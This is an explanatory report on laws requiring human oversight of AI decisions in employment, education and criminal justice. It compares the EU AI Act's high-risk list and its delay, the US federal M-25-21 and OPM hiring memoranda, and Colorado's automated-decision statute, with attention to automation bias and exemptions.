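# Mandatory human oversight of AI in employment, education, and law enforcement and criminal justice

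## What mandatory human oversight means and what can trigger it

Mandatory human oversight is a legal duty to have a person supervise an AI system, with the power to understand, correct, override or stop it. Legislators in the European Union and the United States have adopted several versions of the duty, mainly for systems that help make decisions about individuals. They do not impose it on every use of AI, because checking takes time and some mistakes, such as a poor film recommendation, do little harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends formal, fail-safe oversight for processing that puts people's rights at high risk and accepts lighter arrangements for the rest.

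Every such law must therefore specify when a person has to oversee an AI output before it affects someone. A law's trigger is the condition that makes this duty apply. One common trigger is a sector list, which names areas of life, such as employment or education, or uses of AI within them.

Much of the argument over these lists concerns three areas. In employment, CV-sorting software ranks applicants before a recruiter has read an application. In education, a program scores exams. In law enforcement and criminal justice, police search a database of faces for a match to a suspect's photograph. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, includes CV sorting, exam scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) among the uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

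### Four forms of oversight

"Human oversight" can refer to very different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene to sufficiently reduce the risk of using it. A manager who happens to glance at a tool's results does not qualify. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that a human who is merely present does not satisfy the article, because the human must be able to override the system.

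An effective overseer also needs more than authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) works from four conditions for effectiveness: causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A recruiter who sees only a score out of 100 lacks the relevant knowledge. An exhausted examiner may meet the other three conditions but lack self-control.

Laws place this person at different points in the process, and the placing determines which errors he or she can catch.

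Under an approval rule, nothing happens until a person agrees. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person to a gate. The AI Act contains such a rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer (the body using the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Approval can prevent harm from errors that are visible in a single case, such as a match between two faces that plainly differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval as the strongest form of control and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises. The approver may also see only what the system puts forward. For example, a recruiter who signs off a shortlist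 of twenty may never have opened the four hundred applications ranked below it. And when an AI agent plans and carries out a long chain of steps, nobody can approve every one.

A power to override reverses the default, so the output takes effect unless somebody steps in. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is a switch rather than a gate. For example, a program that gives the operator thirty seconds to object will go ahead if the operator does nothing, whereas one that waits for a click will not. Override suits fast or numerous decisions, but it catches only what the overseer notices in time, and vigilance fades. Baum and Laux also cite an old finding that industrial automation leaves people the more demanding interventions while taking away the practice that would prepare them. They still think that a well-prepared switch can protect people better than a perfunctory gate, and they reserve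 the term "human oversight" for the switch. The AI Act's drafters used the term more broadly, since the article on human oversight includes the two-person approval rule.

Review on request comes after the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a state statute on automated decisions, lets people who suffer an adverse outcome ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, be trained, know the main factors behind the output and not default to it. These requirements are demanding, but the deployer owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Such review is good at catching errors that the affected person is best placed to see, such as a wrong employment date or a confusion with somebody of the same name. Because the person harmed must request it, it misses everyone who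 does not complain, whether from ignorance, fear or fatigue. Some harms are also hard to undo by then, such as when the job has gone to someone else or the suspect has spent the night in a cell.

System-wide monitoring means examining outputs in bulk over days or months. Gaube and colleagues call this the systemic layer and give checking fairness between groups as an example. If a tool that screens job applicants rejects women slightly more often than equally qualified men, a recruiter won't see the pattern in any single file but may see it across a thousand. The remedy is to change the system's settings, retrain it or withdraw it. As Baum and Laux point out, this corrects future decisions but not past ones, so monitoring does little for the applicant whose rejection helped to expose the pattern.

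Since each form of oversight misses different problems, several of these writers recommend layers. Baum and Laux also recommend them because the only plausible overseer is often the person who already uses the tool, such as the recruiter, teacher or officer. That person has a task to finish and may lack critical distance from the system that helps with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same overlap between user and overseer when agents ask their own users for approval as they work. A separate monitor, higher up or outside the team, can restore some of the distance.

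### Automation bias

All of these arrangements rely on people noticing when a machine is wrong. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. They may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms while seeing an AI system's suggested classifications. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were also affected. Carelessness explains only part of this drop, since the EDPS notes that people also hesitate to overrule a system that may later turn out to have been right, and feel unqualified when the data are specialised. It concludes that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts the output mainly because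 a machine produced it, even if a person signs it. Recruiters, examiners and police officers work with different outputs and under different pressures from radiologists, so only evidence from their own work can show how many errors they catch.

The AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias. High-risk AI systems, those subject to the Act's strict requirements, must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on them. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), object that the Act concentrates on providers, the bodies that develop systems or put them on the market, and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The objection seems right, because knowing about automation bias does not give an examiner more time if her employer allows only two minutes per script.

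Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and reached a harsher conclusion, that such policies let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm algorithms do. Green proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm, with empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval through a democratic process before adopting it.

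### What can trigger the duty

A legislator can require human oversight based on the sector, the specific use, the effect on the person, the degree of reliance on the AI, or who makes the decision.

The Colorado statute defines its scope by sector. It covers "consequential decisions", meaning decisions in listed domains that include education and employment. Sectors are easy to name but include many trivial matters, so the statute exempts routine scheduling and classroom personalisation, as long as they do not materially influence who gets what. Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's list of high-risk uses, is narrower from the start. It covers software that scores a school's exams but not software that draws up its timetable.

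An effect trigger depends on what happens to the person. Colorado's right to human review arises only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, a termination or materially worse terms. An applicant who gets the job has no right to review, even if the software that ranked her was defective.

Reliance is harder to define, and the wording of a rule greatly affects which decisions it covers. Suppose a recruiter reads every application with a software score printed at the top and rejects most of the low scorers. A rule confined to decisions "based solely on automated processing", as in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, probably would not cover this case, because a person read the files. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office to US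 federal agencies, uses a middle standard, under which the output must serve as "a principal basis" for the decision. Whether it did so here depends on whether the score or the file supplied the justification for each rejection, and the recruiter may not know. Colorado's standard is material influence, which means the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The recruiter's practice very likely meets that test.

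A trigger that depends on how much a decision relies on AI gives deployers a reason to add a person and describe the system as advisory. US and EU officials have both anticipated this. Under the memorandum, a use can count as high-impact AI, the US federal label for agency uses that need minimum safeguards, whether or not a human oversees it. Similarly, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, under the European Commission's draft guidelines a system does not lose its high-risk status by adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output.

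Whether human oversight is required can depend more on who uses the software than on what it does. The federal memorandum covers only agencies' own use of AI. It applies if a federal veterans' hospital screens job applicants with a CV-sorting tool, but not if a private hospital uses the same tool.

Most laws combine several of these elements, and each addition narrows the duty. For example, an employer in Denver might reject a warehouse worker after a program scores her application. She can obtain a human review under the Colorado statute only if the decision falls in a listed domain (employment qualifies), the score materially influenced it, and the outcome was adverse. She must also ask for the review, and the review must be commercially reasonable.

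### Whom the EU, federal and Colorado rules bind

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It imposes duties on providers and deployers, whether they are private firms or public bodies. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deployers must assign the oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The duties for Annex III uses will start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed the deadlines partly because the necessary technical standards were late.

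The federal memorandum is an instruction from one part of the US executive branch to the rest. It expressly creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a rejected applicant for a federal job cannot sue under it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements after a written risk assessment, and a later administration can replace the whole document, just as this memorandum replaced one from 2024. Its long list of law enforcement uses includes facial recognition, crime forecasts and bail decisions, but the memorandum does not bind local police departments or state courts, which handle most American criminal cases. But its duties are already in force for federal agencies, which had until April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place.

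Colorado's statute binds developers and deployers that do business in the state, for decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It gives individuals rights, but they cannot sue to enforce them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, usually after allowing sixty days to fix a curable violation. Individuals can still bring claims under existing law, such as anti-discrimination law.

A use can therefore appear on all three lists and still fall outside all three laws. For example, none of them requires human oversight when a private employer in Ohio, with no business in Colorado or Europe, uses AI to screen local applicants.

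## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act imposes its oversight duties only on high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as surgical robots. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, exam marking and police risk scoring.

Before selling its program or putting it into use, a provider must determine whether the program falls under Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how. For example, a company that has written a program to read CVs and rank applicants must establish whether the program is an AI system, whether its intended purpose matches a use on the list, and whether an exemption applies.

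Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A program that has learned from past hires what a promising CV looks like clearly does this. Some automated decision software does not, probably including a fixed rule that discards every application without a driving licence. The Act does not apply to such software, even though it can also deny an applicant a job.

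### Eight areas and the uses inside them

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the specific uses it lists are high-risk. Five of the areas relate to jobs, schools, policing and criminal courts.

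| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; categorising them by sensitive characteristics; recognising emotions |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions or assigning people to institutions; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing the appropriate level of education; monitoring students for prohibited behaviour |
| Employment | Recruiting or selecting people; managing work relationships |
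| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that someone will become a victim of crime; polygraphs and similar tools; evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of offending or reoffending; profiling people during investigations |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judicial authorities or alternative dispute resolution; influencing elections or referendums |

The list covers only the uses it names. An AI program that checks payslips for arithmetic errors is used in employment, but it fits neither of the two listed employment uses, so its provider has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The CV-ranking program does fit the recruitment entry.

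Some entries also depend on who uses the system. The law enforcement entries cover police forces and private bodies acting on their behalf, so a force cannot avoid the rules by outsourcing the work. But an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf. The draft guidelines therefore place its system outside the law enforcement area, even though its alerts may be passed to the police.

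Listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. Other EU or national law may forbid it, and Article 5 of the Act bans some practices. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, even with human oversight, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Intended purpose as the test

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The rules can therefore apply before anyone has used the system or been harmed by it, but a provider can also influence the classification by how it describes the product.

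The Commission tries to limit that influence. Under its draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertising shows recruiters using the system to sort candidates. If a provider presents a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the system's intended purpose includes them.

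On this reading, many general assistants would be high-risk unless their providers consistently ruled out the uses in Annex III, which gives providers a strong reason to do so. Responsibility may then pass to the customer, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. A small employer that ranks CVs with a chatbot, against the chatbot's terms, could therefore take on those obligations for a model whose design it cannot alter. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify how far this responsibility extends.

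Human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so it does not take the system out of the high-risk class. A program that ranks applicants for a recruiter to review one by one has the same purpose as a program that sends out rejections by itself, so both are high-risk. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt them, even if the recruiter has real authority and uses it well. An exemption for human review would be hard to enforce, since almost any provider can write a human reviewer into its instructions.

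### The filter and its four conditions

Article 6(3) contains an exemption, which the Commission calls the filter. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This wording comes from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). To use the filter, a provider must show that its system meets at least one of four conditions. The draft guidelines require no separate assessment of the system's risk, but under them the conditions should be read narrowly, with material influence in mind.

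A system may be exempt from high-risk classification because it performs a narrow procedural task. The draft guidelines give the example of software that sorts school applications by the grade or level the applicant entered on the form, without assessing the applicant. If the software also scored applications, or labelled some documents "useful" and others "less useful", it would be doing part of the assessment and would no longer be exempt.

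Another condition covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity, such as a program that flags contradictions in an official's finished decision. The program may refine the decision, but it must not reach a materially different one or change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone the decision affects.

The filter also covers software that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. The Act's example is a program that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. Such a program can matter more than a filing tool because its findings may lead the teacher to change a mark. The Commission therefore requires that the teacher has finished marking, that the program only compares the marks with earlier ones and does not propose new ones, and that whoever reconsiders a mark looks again at the work as well as the discrepancy.

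Finally, a system can qualify by performing a preparatory task. Software that finds the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines before an official decides a benefits claim would probably qualify, because it supplies general information and does not evaluate the claim. Software that recommends a decision on the claim would not qualify, even if the official could ignore the recommendation.

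### Why profiling rules out the filter

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve predicting or judging anything about them.

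All four of the filter's conditions describe software that leaves the evaluation to a person. Profiling is itself an evaluation, so the exception is consistent with them. A program that ranks applicants by suitability or estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending profiles people almost by definition. The filter therefore exempts few of the systems that cause most concern in these sectors, and mainly applies to the clerical software used around such decisions.

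The person profiled can be someone other than the person the decision is about. The Commission describes a tool that compares a company's recruitment decisions with past ones and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. The tool may meet the pattern-detection condition, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. This makes the Act's grading example less certain. A program that reports an unusual batch of marks can qualify for the filter, but one that reports that a particular teacher marks unreliably seems to be evaluating the teacher.

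### Combined systems and self-assessment

Under the draft guidelines, modules count as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so a provider cannot use the filter simply by dividing such a system into small parts. For example, one module could extract qualifications from CVs, another could compare them with the job description and a third could draft the rejection letters. The extraction module might count as a narrow procedural task if taken alone, but its output feeds into the comparison with the job description. The same rule applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions towards a high-risk purpose. A component is exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the assessment.

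This seems the right approach for agents because their separate steps can look harmless. Searching a database, summarising a file and drafting an email are all clerical tasks, but together they can determine who gets an interview.

The provider judges whether the filter applies. It must document its reasons, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Any check by the authorities therefore comes after the system is in use. A wrong classification also affects deployers, because the filter removes their duties too. A school that buys an exempted program, for example, has no obligation under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it. The Commission encourages buyers to look the system up in the database, where they can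 at least see whether the provider has claimed the exemption.

### The criteria for adding a use

Article 7 allows the Commission to amend Annex III without a full new law. It can add a use that falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would need new legislation.

To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria in Article 7(2), which are the closest the Act comes to a general explanation of what belongs on the list. Several concern the harm: whether the use has already caused harm or serious concern, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall disproportionately on a particular group. Others concern the system, including how widely it is used, what data it processes, how autonomously it acts, and whether a human can override it.

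The criteria that best explain why the list includes jobs, schools and policing concern the affected person's position. One is dependence on the outcome, especially where the person cannot reasonably opt out. Another is an imbalance of power, or vulnerability due to status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age. An applicant can avoid an employer's ranking software only by not applying. A pupil is young and usually has to take the exam the school sets, and a suspect has no say in which tools the police use.

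Article 7(2) also lists reversibility as a criterion, but provides that an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A use that threatens none of these would not be a candidate for the high-risk list anyway, so the criterion will favour inclusion in nearly every serious case. It is therefore little help in distinguishing harms of different severity, such as a lost job interview and a night in a cell.

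The Commission must weigh the system's benefits and consider whether existing EU law already provides effective redress or prevention. Either can count against adding a use to the list. Claims for damages do not count as redress here, presumably because money paid later does not prevent the harm.

The Commission therefore considers whether people can override a system when it decides whether to list a type of use, but this does not affect how an individual product is classified. The two rules are compatible because judging a type of use as a whole does not invite every provider to argue that its own reviewers are good enough. The criterion assumes that the power to override reduces risk, but automation bias is a reason to doubt this unless there is evidence that people in the sector actually use that power.

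The criteria also have no weights, and proposed additions are compared with the uses already on the list. Legislators chose the original entries without having to apply Article 7 to each, so grading's presence on the list is weak evidence that it belongs there. The Commission must review the list every year, and it can remove a use that no longer poses significant risks if removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

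### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 requires providers to design their systems for effective human oversight. A provider can build measures into the product, such as a screen that shows the grounds for a score, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as checking a sample of rejected applications, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the provider must describe them in the instructions.

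The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, such as employers, schools and police forces. A deployer must appoint competent overseers, give them the necessary support, use the system according to the instructions and monitor how it operates. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months.

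Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must inform those people, though separate data protection rules govern what the police must disclose. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives a rejected applicant the right to have a person reconsider the decision, whereas the Colorado statute does, within limits.

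The provider indicates the oversight measures, and deployers may organise their own staff and resources as they like to carry them out. A software company may therefore have to decide what counts as adequate checking in workplaces it has never seen. If it recommends that a recruiter review every rejection and the employer allows her ten seconds for each, the employer has arguably followed the measure but not given her the necessary support.

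Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint these overseers. Neither article requires a person to make or approve each decision. Under these two articles, a CV-ranking program could reject applicants automatically while a trained member of staff monitored it and was able to intervene, provided that this arrangement was adequate to the risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a separate law that applies under different conditions, may still restrict such rejections.

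The drafters wrote specific rules where they wanted a person to act before a decision takes effect. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions, and Article 26 forbids police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded footage. These rules would be largely unnecessary if the Act required a human decision in every case.

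It is less clear how anyone will establish that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. A checklist can confirm that a recruiter has had training and can override a ranking. To find out whether she notices bad rankings, someone would have to mix some in with good ones and count how many she catches. Article 14 does not specify a minimum success rate, a minimum time per case or a share of outputs to check.

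Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, and a provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns providers' quality management.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

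Some reports from 2026 still give August 2026 as the start date for the Annex III duties, which was correct earlier in the year but is now wrong. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advised companies to plan for August unless legislators formally amended the law, which they then did. Other parts of the Act did start to apply in August 2026, which may add to the confusion.

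Legislators explained the postponement in Recital 40 of the amendment, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. They wrote that standards and guidance were late, that national authorities were being set up slowly, and that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification. Recital 2, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, adds that these delays had already made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

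The Commission also missed Article 6's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing its classification guidelines, and released only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. In September, the Commission's web page for companies, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to draft guidelines, and there is no sign that the Commission had adopted a final version by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

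These reasons are stronger for providers than for deployers. A company that must prove its product meets detailed technical requirements can fairly complain if nobody has written the standards. A school doesn't need a European standard to give its examiners training, time and the authority to overrule a program, though good instructions from the provider will help.

Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026) reports that the digital rights network EDRi and other civil rights organisations opposed the proposal. AI CERTs' *EU Omnibus Delay Reshapes Regulatory Compliance Timeline* reports that consumer groups warned that a pause could weaken safeguards in sensitive areas. Both are brief second-hand reports from companies that sell compliance products or training, so they are a poor guide to the critics' full arguments. The basic objection to the delay is that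 employers, schools and police forces can use Annex III systems for sixteen more months without the oversight duties of Article 26.

For some systems the gap may last much longer. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amendment extends this exemption to new copies of the same model. If the cut-off moves with the new start date, as the recital suggests, a company could launch a CV-ranking program in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. That deadline protects suspects and pupils at state schools, but people who apply to private employers have no equivalent protection.

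## The US federal government's list for its own agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, also lists uses of AI that need safeguards. An agency can exempt a listed use by showing that something other than the AI output justifies its decisions. Under the AI Act, by contrast, human involvement does not change a system's classification.

M-25-21 applies to independent regulators as well as ordinary departments, and it covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf. It excludes AI inside national security systems, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow its safeguards for high-impact AI.

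AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a significant or legally binding effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, employment, housing, insurance and credit; access to critical government services; and health and safety. A transcript of a job interview, for instance, concerns employment but would rarely meet the definition, because it would rarely justify a rejection. The memorandum's definitions do not specify how much an output must contribute to a decision to be a principal basis for it.

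### Uses presumed to be high-impact

M-25-21 makes the definition easier to apply by naming fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One concerns employment and another concerns law enforcement, including the criminal courts, but none concerns education.

| Area | Uses presumed to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Employment | Determining the terms or conditions of federal employment, including screening applicants; hiring and firing; pay and promotion; managing performance; recommending discipline; reasonable accommodation, such as adjustments for a disability; moving workers to new tasks or teams |
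| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that individuals pose; identifying suspects; forecasting crime; biometric identification; reconstructing faces from genetic information; monitoring social media; digital forensics; cyber intrusions; tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces; tracking people's location; detecting weapons or violence; decisions on bail, pretrial release or detention, sentencing, probation, parole, supervised release and recidivism |
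| Education | None |

Separate categories cover searches for a biometric match among many people in public places, and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country.

Some educational uses can still qualify. A program that decides on federal student loans would probably fall under the category for benefits and loans, and any tool that determines access to education can meet the general definition. But an agency does not have to explain in writing why it considers a use harmless if that use is outside the fifteen categories.

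An official who thinks that a use in one of the listed categories does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer must give that notice to OMB if asked. The presumption is weaker than it looks because the categories cover only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency can therefore argue that its AI is not a principal basis for a decision, first to show that the presumption does not apply and then to rebut it.

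### The minimum practices and the exemptions

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before deployment, they must complete an impact assessment and test the system in a way that reflects its expected use. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk.

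Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer remedies and take feedback from users and the public. The agency can choose the form of oversight, such as human approval or override, but it must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate".

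An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, unless it is running a pilot or has a waiver. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. To grant a waiver, the chief AI officer must personally conclude, after a written risk assessment, that following a particular required practice would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within thirty days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

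Reclassifying a presumed high-impact use as not high-impact is easier than obtaining a waiver. It also exempts the use from all seven required practices, while a waiver exempts it only from the practices named in the waiver. An agency under pressure to deploy a tool therefore has a strong reason to try reclassification first.

### What the 2025 memorandum dropped

Under the Biden administration, OMB director Young's (2024) *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier memorandum known as M-24-10, divided risky AI uses into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". It had a longer list than the memorandum that replaced it.

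The largest loss is in education, which the new list omits entirely. The 2024 list included detecting cheating or plagiarism, influencing admissions, monitoring students, predicting their progress, recommending discipline, and determining access to courses or student aid. The federal government runs few schools, so the omission directly affects fewer people than the same omission from a state law would.

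Most of the policing uses remain on the 2025 list, but it no longer names predicting who will become a victim of crime, detecting gunshots, monitoring prisons or forensic genetics. Some of these may still qualify under other wording. Gunshot detection might count as detecting violent activity, and DNA software that points to a culprit helps to identify a suspect. No other wording obviously covers victim prediction or general prison monitoring. The 2025 list also omits the old category for detecting emotions or deception, which could have covered lie detection in a police interview.

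In employment, the 2025 list adds the reassignment of workers but drops time-on-task tracking, workplace surveillance and automated personnel management. A program that counts the minutes a clerk spends away from the keyboard is now covered only if it qualifies as "performance management".

M-25-21 also dropped several duties that Young had imposed. Young required agencies to tell people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, and to let them opt out in favour of a human alternative where practicable, except in areas such as criminal investigations. Agencies also had to test rights-impacting systems for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and train operators to combat automation bias. M-25-21 still requires agencies to look for unlawful discrimination and to offer an appeal, but applicants who do not know that software helped to reject them have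 little reason to appeal.

The change in threshold may matter more than any use missing from the list. Young's definition of rights-impacting AI already contained the phrase "principal basis", but her presumption applied whenever AI would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision. Only the chief AI officer could rebut it, using a documented risk assessment of the specific system. The officer had to report the finding to OMB within thirty days. Now a less senior official can make the finding, and OMB sees it only on request.

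### The federal hiring memorandum

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, applied the principal-basis test to recruitment in August 2026. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Starr, said that agencies were being "overly cautious" and often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a government target of 80.

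In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), accepts that résumé screening is presumed to be high-impact, but considers it typically not high-impact if an official independently reviews the record and uses it to justify the decision. Human oversight is therefore not enough for the exemption unless the official's own assessment supplies the justification.

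For résumé screening, Kupor sets these conditions:

- The AI finds, extracts and summarises evidence relevant to the eligibility criteria, and identifies the document behind each conclusion.
- An authorised official reviews the whole application package, which may include the AI summary, and evaluates it against the requirements.
- The official justifies the decision by reference to the underlying record, and would reach the same result from the source documents themselves.
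- The agency checks the AI's accuracy by sampling and quality assurance, with particular attention to findings that would eliminate an applicant.

Suppose a program reports that an applicant for an accounting job lacks the required degree. The official must open the application and check the education section and any transcript. If she also finds that the degree is missing and records this, the application justifies the rejection. The AI output is a principal basis for the rejection if she only reads the program's summary and clicks "agree".

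Kupor says explicitly that nominal review does not count. An agency must treat a use as high-impact if officials in practice approve outputs without independently reviewing the record, or if software recommends rejecting someone and the official's recorded reasons merely restate the software's.

Ranking and scoring are also presumed high-impact, but Kupor exempts them on similar terms. Each score must be traceable to the applicant's own answers and to the agency's crediting plan, which sets out how to award points. The official must be able to review how the program derived the score, confirm that it follows from the plan, and certify the result. Otherwise the score is likely to be a principal basis for the decision, even if a person certifies it.

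This works best when the plan leaves little to judgement, such as when five years' experience earns ten points and an official can count the years. If the plan instead awards up to ten points for leadership, she can see which passage the program cited but may have no way to confirm that seven is the right score. Kupor also allows her to review the derivation "in summary form", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to consider the whole package.

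The memorandum is guidance, and M-25-21 prevails if they conflict. OPM consulted OMB, but each agency remains responsible for classifying its own uses of AI. Even when a use is not high-impact, the agency must verify that AI-assisted ranking correctly applies veterans' preference and that disabled applicants can use the system. It must also verify that any existing process for reconsideration remains available, but the memorandum does not create a new right to a review.

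### Can anyone check independent review?

In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, Alder (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the guidance generally a positive step. But he objected that software can summarise candidates and recommend whom to hire without being subject to the minimum practices, even though this clearly affects the outcome.

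The objection has force because a summary can influence a decision without being part of its stated justification. It can direct an official's attention to an applicant's short employment gap and away from twelve years of relevant work. Her written reasons may accurately cite only the résumé, even though she would have decided differently without the summary. M-25-21 recognises that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, but its trigger still requires the output to be a principal basis for the decision.

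An auditor can easily check parts of Kupor's test, including whether the official recorded a conclusion, whether her reasons cite specific documents, and whether those documents support them. The auditor could also use software logs to check whether she opened the application and for how long. None of these checks establishes that she would have reached the same result without the AI. To test that, an agency could give a sample of the same applications to other officials without the AI output and compare the decisions. A consistent shift towards the program's recommendations would be evidence of automation bias, though disagreement in any one case would not prove it, since recruiters disagree anyway.

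Kupor requires agencies to sample the AI's accuracy, but not to run a test of this kind on the reviewers. His optional model wording commits an agency to reconsider its classification if audits show that the review is not working as documented, but it does not specify how often to audit. OPM plans to address AI-assisted steps when it oversees agencies' hiring, so an outside check is possible.

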